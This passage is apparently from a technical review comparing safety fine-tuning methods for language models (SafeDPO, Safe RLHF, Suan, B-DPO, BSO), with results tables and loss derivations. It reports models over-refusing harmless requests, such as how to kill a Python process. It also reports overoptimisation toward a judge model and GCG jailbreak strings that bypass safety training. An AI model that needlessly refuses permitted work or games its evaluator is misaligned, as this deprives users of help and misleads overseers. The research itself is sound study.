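| DPO-Harmless | 0.5 | 75.7% | 6.7 | 83.8% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 7.7 | 94.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 7.7 | 96.6% |
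| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 7.6 | 96.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 8.1 | 100% |

GPT-4 rated every method safer than the cost model did, by 3 to 9 percentage points, but the two ranked the methods almost identically on safety. Helpfulness scores from GPT-4 and the Beaver reward model differed sharply. DPO-Helpful has the highest score from the reward model and nearly the lowest from GPT-4.

The cost model classified 25 of SafeDPO's 798 answers as unsafe, compared with 435 of the reference model's. The reference model's answer was also unsafe on 24 of those 25 prompts, so SafeDPO introduced only one new failure. Safe RLHF answered 9 of these prompts safely, so at least some of these failures were avoidable. GPT-4 classified none of SafeDPO's answers as unsafe. Even if GPT-4 made no mistakes, zero failures in 798 answers would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4% on similar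 prompts.

To check that the results did not depend on the random seed, Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF three times each. The average cost was −6.2 for SafeDPO and −2.7 for Safe RLHF, a difference of more than five standard errors. SafeDPO's lead in helpfulness, 4.4 against 3.2, was only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence from three runs. Safe RLHF's results also varied more from run to run. Its total training time was about 25 times SafeDPO's, including training the reward and cost models.

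Kim and colleagues then applied SafeDPO with the same settings to models of other sizes. The harmless ratios were 96.4% and 95.5% for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and 97.2%, 97.9% and 97.0% for the 7-, 8- and 13-billion-parameter Llama models. (The 7-billion model scored 96.9% in the main comparison, a difference of three answers.) Helpfulness stayed between 4.3 and 4.9 except in the largest model, which scored 7.6. These results suggest that SafeDPO needs little retuning for a new model in this size range. They do not show that it keeps its lead over other methods, because Kim and colleagues reported no baselines at the other sizes.

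### Filtering, swapping and the margin

As published, SafeDPO drops some pairs, swaps the labels in others and adds a safety margin Δ to the loss. Kim and colleagues added the same margin to their three versions of plain DPO, so readers can estimate what each change contributes.

| Training labels | Harmless ratio, Δ = 0 | Harmless ratio, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 51.6% | 9.2 |
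| Helpfulness labels, unsafe winners removed | 50.5% | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| Harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO's relabelled data | comparable to Safe RLHF | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Removing every pair with an unsafe winner raises the harmless ratio to only 50.5%, about five points above the reference model. This filtering removes the pairs in which a safe answer was available but the unsafe one was more helpful. In the remaining pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the safe answer is also the more helpful one, so a model can fit the labels by learning what makes an answer helpful, without learning to give up helpfulness for safety.

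The margin does little better on the original helpfulness labels, with a harmless ratio of 51.6%. The loss formula suggests that this is because the margin works in the opposite direction when the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe. For these pairs, h_l − h_w is −1, so the margin lowers their starting weight from 0.5 to about 0.00005. This is almost the same as deleting them, and the result is close to that of filtering.

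The clearest test of the swap is the model that combines filtering with the margin. It reaches 62.1%. SafeDPO with Δ = 10 reaches 97.2% and, according to the published rules, differs only by including the swapped pairs. The swapped pairs therefore account for a gain of 35 percentage points. They also account for most of the loss in helpfulness, which falls from 8.8 to 4.9 on the Beaver scale.

In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues gave a rule that keeps pairs with two unsafe answers. The conference version gives a different rule, yet the results in the ablation tables are identical to the last digit. At least one version must therefore misdescribe the runs behind these tables. If those runs kept the pairs, SafeDPO differed from the filtered model in two ways, and it is not certain that swapping accounts for all 35 points. Swapping is still the most plausible cause, because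 training a model to prefer the more helpful of two unsafe answers is unlikely to make it safer.

The margin has a strong effect when the labels favour safe answers, though a weak one when they favour unsafe answers, which complicates the claim that it is only a minor addition. Harmlessness labels should already favour the safe answer in a mixed pair, much as SafeDPO's swap does. Adding a margin of 10 raises their harmless ratio from 76.8% to 93.9%, about three points below SafeDPO's. SafeDPO's remaining advantage is mainly in helpfulness, 4.9 against 3.4, probably because it still uses helpfulness labels to choose between two safe answers.

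### Why a very large margin reduces helpfulness

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with the margin Δ set to 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless ratio was high every time, and they conclude that safety is not sensitive to Δ. The differences are small in percentage points, but less so as a share of the unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO without a margin as comparable to Safe RLHF, which left 11% of answers unsafe, whereas SafeDPO with Δ = 10 left about 3%. The margin may therefore remove most of the failures that remain after swapping.

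Helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. A mixed pair's weight is σ(Δ − gap), which stays near 1 until the log-ratio gap approaches Δ. With Δ = 50, the gap must reach about 53 before the weight falls below 0.05. For 200-token answers and β = 0.1, this requires changing every token's probability by a factor of about 3.8, compared with 1.4 at Δ = 10.

Three passes over the data are unlikely to take the model that far, so the updates suppress unsafe answers at full strength throughout training. Kim and colleagues compare this to unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted text and has produced degenerate output in earlier experiments. Pairs of two safe answers teach the model which one is more useful, but they lose influence by comparison because they have no margin. Their weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns them.

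### Refusing harmless requests

Kim and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, resemble dangerous ones. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers and counted both partial and full refusals.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
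|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO-Harmless | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the harmless prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 8. On the 200 unsafe prompts, SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 31. This trade-off looks good when nearly half the prompts are unsafe, as in this benchmark, but it depends on what users ask. Suppose that 1% of prompts are unsafe and the rest are as easy to misread as XSTest's harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, SafeDPO would then give about 16 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF and about 910 more needless refusals. Most ordinary prompts are much easier to recognise as harmless, so the number of extra refusals should be far lower in practice.

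The refusals suggest that the model reacts to single words. When asked how to kill a Python process, a routine task for a programmer, SafeDPO advised contacting an IT professional. When asked how to crush an empty soda can, it warned that this might be dangerous and should wait for an adult's instructions. XSTest may also count the model's refusal to give Princess Leia's private email address as a failure, but Kim and colleagues defend that refusal because an invented address could belong to a real person.

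Kim and colleagues attribute the higher refusal rate to the hard constraint, but this doesn't fully explain it. The constraint forbids unsafe answers, and explaining how to kill a Python process is safe, so the constraint would not make the ideal policy in their proof refuse. The refusals must come from how the trained network generalises, and the training data may encourage them. If words such as "kill" appear mostly in dangerous requests, the model has few examples from which to learn the exceptions. Kim and colleagues suggest adding data to reduce excessive caution and trying losses similar to IPO. They report only one SafeDPO setting on XSTest, so it is unclear whether a smaller margin would lead to fewer refusals.

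### Why people and GPT-4 disagree about helpfulness

For the human evaluation, Kim and colleagues took the last 100 questions in the test set and generated two answers to each from the reference model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Five people who had passed a screening test labelled the answers.

| Method | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
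| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

These ratings show a large effect of safety training, but they cannot establish whether SafeDPO or Safe RLHF is safer. With 200 answers per model, the standard error of each safety figure is nearly two percentage points, and the two methods differ by only 1.1 points. The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions about particular dangers, because the dataset's original labelling scheme had 14 categories of harm, which leaves about seven questions per category. People rated only three models, so no human ratings compare SafeDPO with SACPO or with DPO trained on harmlessness labels.

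Human raters judged the reference model by far the most helpful of the three, while GPT-4 rated it the least helpful, mainly because they applied different definitions of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told the human raters to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. In their example, a frustrated user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One answer describes ways to do it, and the other suggests taking breaks, breathing exercises and talking to someone. They instructed the raters to label the first answer helpful and harmful, and the second unhelpful and harmless.

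In the paper's first version, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both answers could count as helpful, since one serves the request and the other the person's underlying need. They defined helpfulness as serving the request because raters applied that definition more consistently. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF often follow the other interpretation, and for this prompt they mark the calming answer as more helpful. This is surprising because the dataset's creators wanted to keep judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separate. In Dai and colleagues' example about becoming a serial killer, the answer that complies is supposed to be rated more helpful.

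Under the literal definition of helpfulness, a model that declines every dangerous request must score badly on a test full of dangerous requests, so SafeDPO's 49.9% doesn't mean that half of its answers were useless. Since 94.3% of its answers were safe and 49.9% were helpful, which adds up to 144.2%, at least 44.2% must have been both. For the reference model that share can be at most 43%, because only 43% of its answers were safe. So even by the literal definition, SafeDPO gave at least as many safe and helpful answers as the reference model.

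GPT-4's scores have the opposite bias. Its instructions for judging helpfulness did not mention safety, but it gave very low marks to detailed harmful answers. When a user asked for the best scams, DPO-Helpful listed eight and received 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, depending on the wording of the instructions. SafeDPO suggested legal ways of making money and received 8 to 10. When another user wanted to hack a smart toaster to burn someone's food, SafeDPO recommended recipes that need no electrical appliances, and GPT-4 gave this answer 8 out of 10.

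Kim and colleagues tried to remove this bias by comparing helpfulness only where both models' answers were safe, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. SafeDPO's win rate against DPO-Helpful fell from 84.5% to 62.1%, so much of its apparent advantage had come from safety. Its win rate against Safe RLHF fell from 65.9% to 59.7%. SafeDPO still beat every baseline, which suggests that its safe answers are useful. But the restriction leaves out the prompts on which DPO-Helpful gave an unsafe answer, and those may be the prompts where a safe and useful answer is hardest to write.

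### Judges that share training data with the models

The choice of judge affects Safe RLHF's score even more. When Kim and colleagues used version 1.0 of the Beaver judges, Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness, DPO-Helpful 4.9 and SafeDPO 1.3. With the unified judges, Safe RLHF scored 4.2, slightly below SafeDPO.

The version 1.0 reward model is nearly a copy of the one used to train Safe RLHF, so it probably overrates many of the same answers. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards those answers. Kim and colleagues call this overoptimisation towards a particular evaluator, and the drop in scores under other judges supports their explanation. Even the version 1.0 cost model rated a larger share of SafeDPO's answers as harmless, 96% against 91.3% for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had the better average cost because many of its answers scored far below the threshold.

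The unified judges are less closely tied to Safe RLHF, but Kim and colleagues go too far in calling them independent. The reward and cost models were both trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, according to PKU-Alignment's model card for the reward model, *Beaver's Reward Model*. SafeDPO uses safety labels from the same project to decide which pairs to swap, so the unified cost model may favour it. SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF in the share of safe answers was 7.9 percentage points under that cost model, 3.4 under GPT-4 and 1.1 under human raters. A bias towards SafeDPO in the cost model would produce this pattern, but the leads could also differ because GPT-4's scores were close to their maximum and people rated a much smaller set.

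The training and test prompts both come from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts may not represent the variety of real situations. They use only XSTest to check prompts from outside the dataset. Experiments with other models in *Suan* use the same dataset, so they do not entirely remove this limitation.

Relying on one dataset is a concern if its labels are wrong. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked 43,452 pairs from the larger PKU-SafeRLHF collection and classified the preferred answer as unsafe in 82.2% of them. Much of this is expected, because the preference label marks the safer of two answers, and both can be unsafe. SafeDPO avoids this problem by using a separate safety label for each answer. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also describes a pair whose safety labels are effectively reversed, where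 the answer marked safe assists with an illegal request and the one marked unsafe does not. Training on such a pair with SafeDPO would push the model towards the harmful answer. A cost model trained on the same labels would learn to rate that answer as safe, so the harmless ratio could fail to reveal the mistake.

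## DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and Suan compared on eight model families

*Suan*, by Oleksandr Cherednichenko and Roman Klypa, is an outside test of SafeDPO that compares it with DPO, IPO and a new method, Suan, on eight models. DPO and SafeDPO gave the fewest harmful answers, but they also refused many harmless requests and wrote worse answers than the models they started from. IPO preserved answer quality but improved safety much less. Suan was safer than IPO but less safe than DPO and SafeDPO, and its refusal rate was about the same as IPO's. Cherednichenko and Klypa blame much of the damage on likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the winning answers.

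### Training and tests

The eight models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and come from different developers. Cherednichenko and Klypa started from the base versions, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They first trained each one on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and used the result as the reference model. They then trained with each preference method for one pass over PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. To save memory, they compressed the models to 4-bit precision and trained only small added matrices (LoRA).

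DPO was trained on ordinary preference pairs of safe and unsafe answers, selected using the safety labels. The safe answer was apparently always the winner, so even "plain" DPO learned from data ordered by safety. The results support this reading, because DPO cut harmful answers sharply here, whereas DPO with helpfulness labels made Kim and colleagues' model less safe. The experiment therefore mainly compares losses and doesn't show what relabelling adds to the original helpfulness labels.

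The 1,590 harmful requests came from MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. The score is the share of these requests that got an unsafe answer. Cherednichenko and Klypa left adversarial jailbreaks, which disguise or alter a request to get past a model's training, for future work. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless prompts from XSTest and 1,320 difficult ones from OR-Bench. Flow-Judge, a small open model, rated the quality of answers to AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and ArenaHard from 1 to 5.

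### Safety, refusals and quality

The first table gives averages over the eight models. The column for harmful requests also averages the four test sets.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench | AlpacaEval quality | MT-Bench quality | ArenaHard quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 | 4.11 | 3.72 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 | 3.79 | 3.36 |
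| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 | 4.09 | 3.55 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 | 2.95 | 2.01 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 | 4.24 | 3.88 |

SafeDPO's refusal rate on XSTest is somewhat higher than the 12.4% reported in the SafeDPO paper. Surprisingly, DPO refused even more often than SafeDPO. One possible reason is that SafeDPO's data also includes pairs of two safe answers, where a useful answer can be preferred to a refusal. If DPO was trained only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, it had no such examples.

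Suan answered nearly twice as many harmful requests as DPO and more than three times as many as SafeDPO, so Cherednichenko and Klypa are generous to describe it as closing the gap with DPO. They call IPO's safety gains marginal, which is a little harsh because IPO cut harmful answers by more than a third on average. On Llama-3.1, IPO's rate of harmful answers was 10.8%, close to Suan's 8.9%, and it refused fewer harmless requests than Suan.

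Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests answered harmfully, the percentage of OR-Bench requests refused, and the MT-Bench quality score.

| Model | DPO | IPO | SafeDPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 6.3 / 45.4 / 3.90 | 19.2 / 5.6 / 4.18 | 3.4 / 26.7 / 2.28 | 11.1 / 3.7 / 4.14 |
| Falcon3-7B | 3.7 / 29.1 / 3.79 | 33.1 / 2.9 / 4.27 | 6.4 / 10.9 / 4.15 | 11.5 / 3.7 / 4.48 |
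| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 / 29.9 / 3.66 | 9.9 / 2.5 / 3.86 | 4.3 / 21.9 / 2.79 | 8.2 / 3.6 / 4.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7 / 11.1 / 3.74 | 32.4 / 3.0 / 4.13 | 3.3 / 18.9 / 1.71 | 14.6 / 3.3 / 4.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3 / 34.6 / 4.04 | 28.5 / 4.4 / 4.20 | 7.6 / 19.4 / 4.14 | 10.6 / 5.0 / 4.42 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.1 / 33.8 / 3.85 | 22.5 / 3.8 / 4.09 | 4.1 / 22.3 / 3.22 | 12.3 / 3.5 / 4.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3 / 38.2 / 3.58 | 30.1 / 4.9 / 3.95 | 5.0 / 24.1 / 2.34 | 10.9 / 4.2 / 4.05 |
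| OLMo-3-7B | 7.0 / 31.5 / 3.72 | 34.9 / 5.2 / 4.03 | 6.6 / 20.8 / 2.98 | 13.8 / 4.8 / 4.19 |

SafeDPO did the most damage to Gemma-2. The model's MT-Bench score fell to 1.71, below the 2.68 of the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64% to 33%, and random guessing would score about 25%. On another benchmark, its answers scored 9.86 out of 10 for variety but 1.12 for usefulness, as one would expect if the model often writes nonsense.

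A model that writes nonsense also gives few harmful answers, so Cherednichenko and Klypa mark safety scores as irrelevant where quality had collapsed. Some of SafeDPO's low average rate of harmful answers probably comes from models that could no longer write properly. On Falcon3 and Qwen3, where SafeDPO's MT-Bench quality stayed close to the reference model's, it was no safer than DPO. Across the four sets of harmful requests, SafeDPO answered 3.3% on Falcon3 and 6.7% on Qwen3, compared with 3.0% and 3.3% for DPO.

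Suan also lowered average MMLU accuracy, to about one point below the reference model's. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 79% to 67% under Suan, a larger drop than under DPO.

### How the winner can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio gap, so training can reduce it by raising the winner's log-probability, lowering the loser's, or lowering both while the loser's falls faster.

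Suppose the winner starts with a log-probability of −40 and the loser with −42, and training lowers them to −60 and −90. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap is now 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06, even though the winner is nearly 500 million times less likely than before. The probability that both answers lost has gone to other answers, which may be good or bad.

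A training step that is supposed to help the winner can hurt it because both answers depend on the same parameters. Let g_w be the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the winner's log-probability fastest, and g_l the same for the loser. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so to a first approximation

change in log π(w) ∝ |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

The first term is the direct effect of raising the winner's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the loser's. If the two gradients overlap enough, the second term is larger and the winner's probability falls. The gap still grows, because its change is proportional to |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative.

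Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the winners' likelihood while training Gemma-2. It fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO, but stayed much closer to its starting value under Suan. When they varied β on Llama-3.1, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01, and across the range, changing β did not predictably limit how far DPO or SafeDPO drifted from the reference model. We would expect this from SafeDPO's swapped pairs, because β affects how fast the model moves on them but sets no stopping point.

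### When training on refusals produces compliance

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that displacement can reverse the intended effect of safety training. They first trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability moved to "Yes". "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the direction that separates them has little to do with saying no.

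They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model determined which was preferred. The models already tended to refuse, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

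Razin and colleagues looked for the pairs responsible by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, a score they named CHES. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts this diagnosis but proposes keeping the similar pairs as noisy comparisons, outside a fixed DPO-style loss.

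Razin and colleagues tested DPO, and in some runs IPO, but no relabelling method. Their result still bears on SafeDPO's three rules. Dropping pairs of two unsafe answers should remove one source of displacement, but pairs of two safe answers remain, and on a dangerous prompt both answers may well be refusals.

Displacement made models comply in these experiments, but the DPO models in *Suan* refused too much. The kind of preference pair may explain the difference. When both answers are refusals, lowering the probability of the losing answer makes the model less likely to refuse in general. When the losing answer complies with a harmful request, lowering its probability makes the model less likely to comply, and other refusals or broken text can become more likely.

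According to CHES, mixed pairs should cause less displacement, yet the winners' likelihood still fell in *Suan*. Length may be part of the reason. Without the length adjustment that Razin and colleagues made in the refusal experiment, the pairs that caused the most displacement often had a loser longer than the winner, and a harmful set of instructions is usually longer than a refusal.

### Why DPO stops helping the safe answer

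DPO multiplies the pushes on the winner and the loser by the same weight, σ(−gap). Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this suits refusal training poorly. Once the model has learned to avoid the harmful answer in a pair, the gap is large and the weight is small, so the safe answer gets little further help even if it has become less likely. In the numerical example above, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.06 by the time the winner has lost almost all its probability. They also found that the words of safe answers were less probable after DPO than in the original model.

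Zhao, Cai and colleagues split the objective into two parts, one that trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, and one that makes harmful answers less likely. The refusal part continues to train the model after harmful answers have become unlikely. They compared this method with DPO on pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to a harmful one. SafeDPO's swap produces the same order, but they did not test SafeDPO or its margin.

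The margin keeps a mixed pair's weight high for longer, so training would raise the safe answer's probability for longer. But it would also lower the unsafe answer's probability for longer, which lowers the safe answer's probability too wherever the two answers overlap.

Over-refusal may occur without displacement. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces it to how refusals generalise. Training a model to refuse one toxic prompt also changes its behaviour on other prompts, and the change is larger for prompts that affect the parameters in similar ways. Harmless prompts that sound toxic are very similar in this sense. In the paper's experiments, models refused more than 20% of such prompts after safety training, and this over-refusal appeared early. Cherednichenko and Klypa show that displacement and over-refusal occur together under DPO and SafeDPO, but not that one causes the other.

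### Suan's two loss terms

Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that training almost never reaches the ideal solution from which DPO derives its loss, so the size and direction of each update matter more. They therefore chose the updates first and worked back to a loss:

preference term: −log σ( log π(w) − log π(l) + τ )

reference term: β × [ log cosh(½ log(π(w)/π₀(w))) + log cosh(½ log(π(l)/π₀(l))) ]

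The preference term compares the answers' current probabilities and does not use the reference model. Its weight is σ(log π(l) − log π(w) − τ), which is largest while the model still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner. With τ = 1, the weight is 0.27 if the two answers are equally likely and falls to 0.05 once the winner is seven times as likely. This reweighting works in the opposite direction to SafeDPO's margin. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight falls to 0.05 only when training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by about e²⁹, and SafeDPO's margin delays that point much further.

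The reference term counters displacement directly because it applies to each answer separately. If the winner's probability falls below its starting value, the term pulls it back up, whatever has happened to the loser. The log cosh function is nearly flat close to zero and becomes linear further out, so the pull grows at first and then levels off. A squared penalty, a common alternative, pulls harder the further the model moves and can come to dominate training.

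In this loss, β is the weight of the reference term, and the higher it was set, the closer Llama-3.1 stayed to its reference model. To see why, suppose the two answers start out equally likely and training can move each log-probability freely. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the winner's probability by about 3.6 and divides the loser's by the same factor. With β = 1, the factor is about 1.6. The optimum is finite even though the labels are unanimous, so Suan, like IPO, cannot enforce a hard constraint. This is consistent with the harmful answers that remain after training with it.

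The preference term is also sensitive to answer length, a weakness the paper does not discuss. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers almost always have lower values. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, a harmful answer has 200, and each token has a log-probability of −1. The refusal's log-probability is then 180 higher, so the pair has almost no weight from the start. The model may still be quite likely to give some harmful answer to that prompt, since there are many ways to write one. DPO avoids this by measuring changes in log-probability relative to the reference model.

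### Suan's tuning advantage

Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings through their own experiments but ran DPO, IPO and SafeDPO with the default settings from the original papers. Those defaults came from other models and training set-ups, so the comparison favours Suan.

They also chose τ using AlpacaEval, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, which are used again in the final comparison. This probably matters less, because on Llama-3.1, values of τ from 0.5 to 3 gave between 9.8% and 12.3% harmful answers and between 7.0% and 9.1% needless refusals, so Suan would have kept most of its lead over DPO on refusals with any of them. The chosen settings scored 4.60 on AlpacaEval in the tuning experiment and 4.46 in the main one. That 0.14-point difference between two runs is twice Suan's average lead over IPO, although Suan scored higher than IPO on all eight models.

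Testing several values of β makes the comparison fairer to the baselines. At every value, the model trained with Suan refused less and wrote better answers than the same model trained with DPO or SafeDPO. But this test covers one model and does not vary SafeDPO's margin, which may affect answer quality more than β does. Training on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, gave the same order on AlpacaEval, with scores from 2.65 for SafeDPO to 4.02 for Suan. HH-RLHF marks which answer people chose but has no separate safety labels, so it is a poor test of SafeDPO's rules.

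### B-DPO and uneven learning

Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute overfitting in safety training to models comprehending winning and losing answers unequally well. They estimate comprehension by how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word, averaged over the answer. The models they studied tended to score higher on the safe answer when the prompt was unsafe and on the losing answer when it was harmless.

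To test whether the imbalance matters, Zhao, Wang and colleagues divided 20,000 pairs into a balanced and an imbalanced half and ran DPO on each. The imbalanced half produced a larger gap between winners and losers but a less safe model. For Mistral-7B, the difference in safety was 1.3 percentage points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts. The effects are small, and the halves may differ in other ways, such as the length of the answers. Still, the results again show that a growing gap is a poor sign of successful safety training.

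Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios inside the DPO loss by separate weights that add up to 2. The answer with the higher comprehension score gets the smaller weight. If its score is twice the other's, the weights are about 0.52 and 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall size of the update the same as in DPO. Measuring the scores in advance added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour training run.

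Unlike Razin and colleagues or Zhao, Cai and colleagues, they tested SafeDPO. For unsafe prompts, they trained every method on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to StrongReject prompts and, in the last column, to prompts with text added by GCG, an automated search for strings that bypass a model's safety training.

| Method | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B under GCG |
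|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.5% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 84.0% | 70.3% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| SafeDPO | 86.5% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 46.7% |
| B-DPO | 92.0% | 73.5% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

SafeDPO did slightly better than DPO on direct requests, but it left Mistral much less safe under the GCG attack than before training. This weakness may not be general, because the GCG test used only 25 samples to develop the attack and SafeDPO improved Vicuna's result on the same test.

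B-DPO's success is hard to reconcile with the gradient argument. On unsafe prompts the models usually understand the safe answer better, so B-DPO weakens the push toward the safe answer and strengthens the push away from the unsafe one. That should make displacement worse, and it is nearly the reverse of what Zhao, Cai and colleagues recommend. The B-DPO paper plots only the gap between the answers, so we can't tell whether the preferred answers became less likely. It also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so its safety gains may have come with more needless refusals.

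The same tests suggest that SafeDPO's loss may not be the only cause of its collapse in *Suan*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SafeDPO moved Qwen2 from 71.2% to 71.5% and Mistral from 39.0% to 38.4%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well and used learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every method. These rates are not directly comparable, because LoRA usually calls for higher ones, but a loss whose gradient stays near full strength is especially sensitive to step size. Nobody has yet run SafeDPO on the eight models with a lower learning rate or a smaller margin.

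## BSO puts a safety penalty into the loss

SafeDPO's label swapping amounts to an infinite penalty on every unsafe answer, so a developer cannot choose how much helpfulness to give up for safety. *BSO* (Bregman Safety Optimization), which Tien-Phat Nguyen, Truong Nguyen and colleagues released in May 2026, starts from a finite penalty. It derives a family of losses whose ideal solution is the best policy for the chosen penalty. That result holds for the original helpfulness labels, but Nguyen and colleagues trained with swapped ones.

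### The ratio between two answers

BSO subtracts a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer, so the best policy is the usual closed-form solution with r − Ch in place of r. As in SafeDPO, h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Dividing the probability of one answer, a, by that of another, b, cancels Z, and the Bradley–Terry model ties the unknown rewards to the labels. If a share p of the helpfulness labels favours a, then exp(r(a) − r(b)) equals p/(1 − p). Proposition 1 in the paper combines these two steps:

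π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × exp(−C(h_a − h_b)/β)

The three factors are the reference model's preference, the labellers' preference and the safety penalty. If both answers have the same safety label, the safety penalty is 1 and the solution is the same as plain DPO's.

In the two-answer example, the reference model gives both answers equal probability, β is 1, and 73% of labels favour the unsafe answer, so the odds of an unsafe answer are 2.72 to 1. A penalty of 3 multiplies those odds by e⁻³ to give 0.135, which means about 12% of answers are unsafe. A penalty of 5 reduces this to about 2%. Because the formula divides C by β, the same penalty has a much stronger effect when β is small. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 1.2 is enough to reach 12%, and a penalty of 3 leaves about two unsafe answers in a billion.

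The ratios between all pairs of answers determine the whole policy, so a model that gets every ratio right is the best policy. Nguyen and colleagues rearrange the formula into one ratio that comes from the labels and one that comes from the model:

data ratio = (1 − p)/p

model ratio R = exp(−(gap + C(h_w − h_l)))

Here p is the share of labels that favour w over l, and the gap is the log-ratio gap from DPO. Training should make the two ratios equal.

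### From a Bregman divergence to a loss

A Bregman divergence measures how far apart two numbers are with the help of a bowl-shaped curve, φ, called the generator. To compare u with v, draw the tangent to the curve at v and extend it to u. The divergence is the height of the curve above the tangent at that point:

D(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − φ′(v)(u − v)

The divergence is zero when the two numbers are equal and positive otherwise. With φ(x) = x², it is the squared difference, so 2 is as far from 1 as 101 is from 100. With φ(x) = x log x − x, the divergence of 2 from 1 is 0.39 and that of 101 from 100 is 0.005, because this choice of φ gives more weight to relative errors.

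BSO uses the divergence between the data ratio and the model ratio. Nobody knows the data ratio for a particular pair, but the labels supply it on average, because they favour w with probability p and l with probability 1 − p. This turns the divergence into a loss that needs only the model ratio, apart from a constant:

φ′(R)R − φ(R) − φ′(1/R)

The last term accounts for the same two answers with the label reversed. With enough data and model capacity, every strictly convex generator leads to the same best policy. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) had proved this for ordinary preference training with their method, BPO, in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. Nguyen and colleagues add the penalty to the model ratio and keep the rest of BPO's construction.

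Plain DPO corresponds to a logistic generator. With the penalty included, that generator gives

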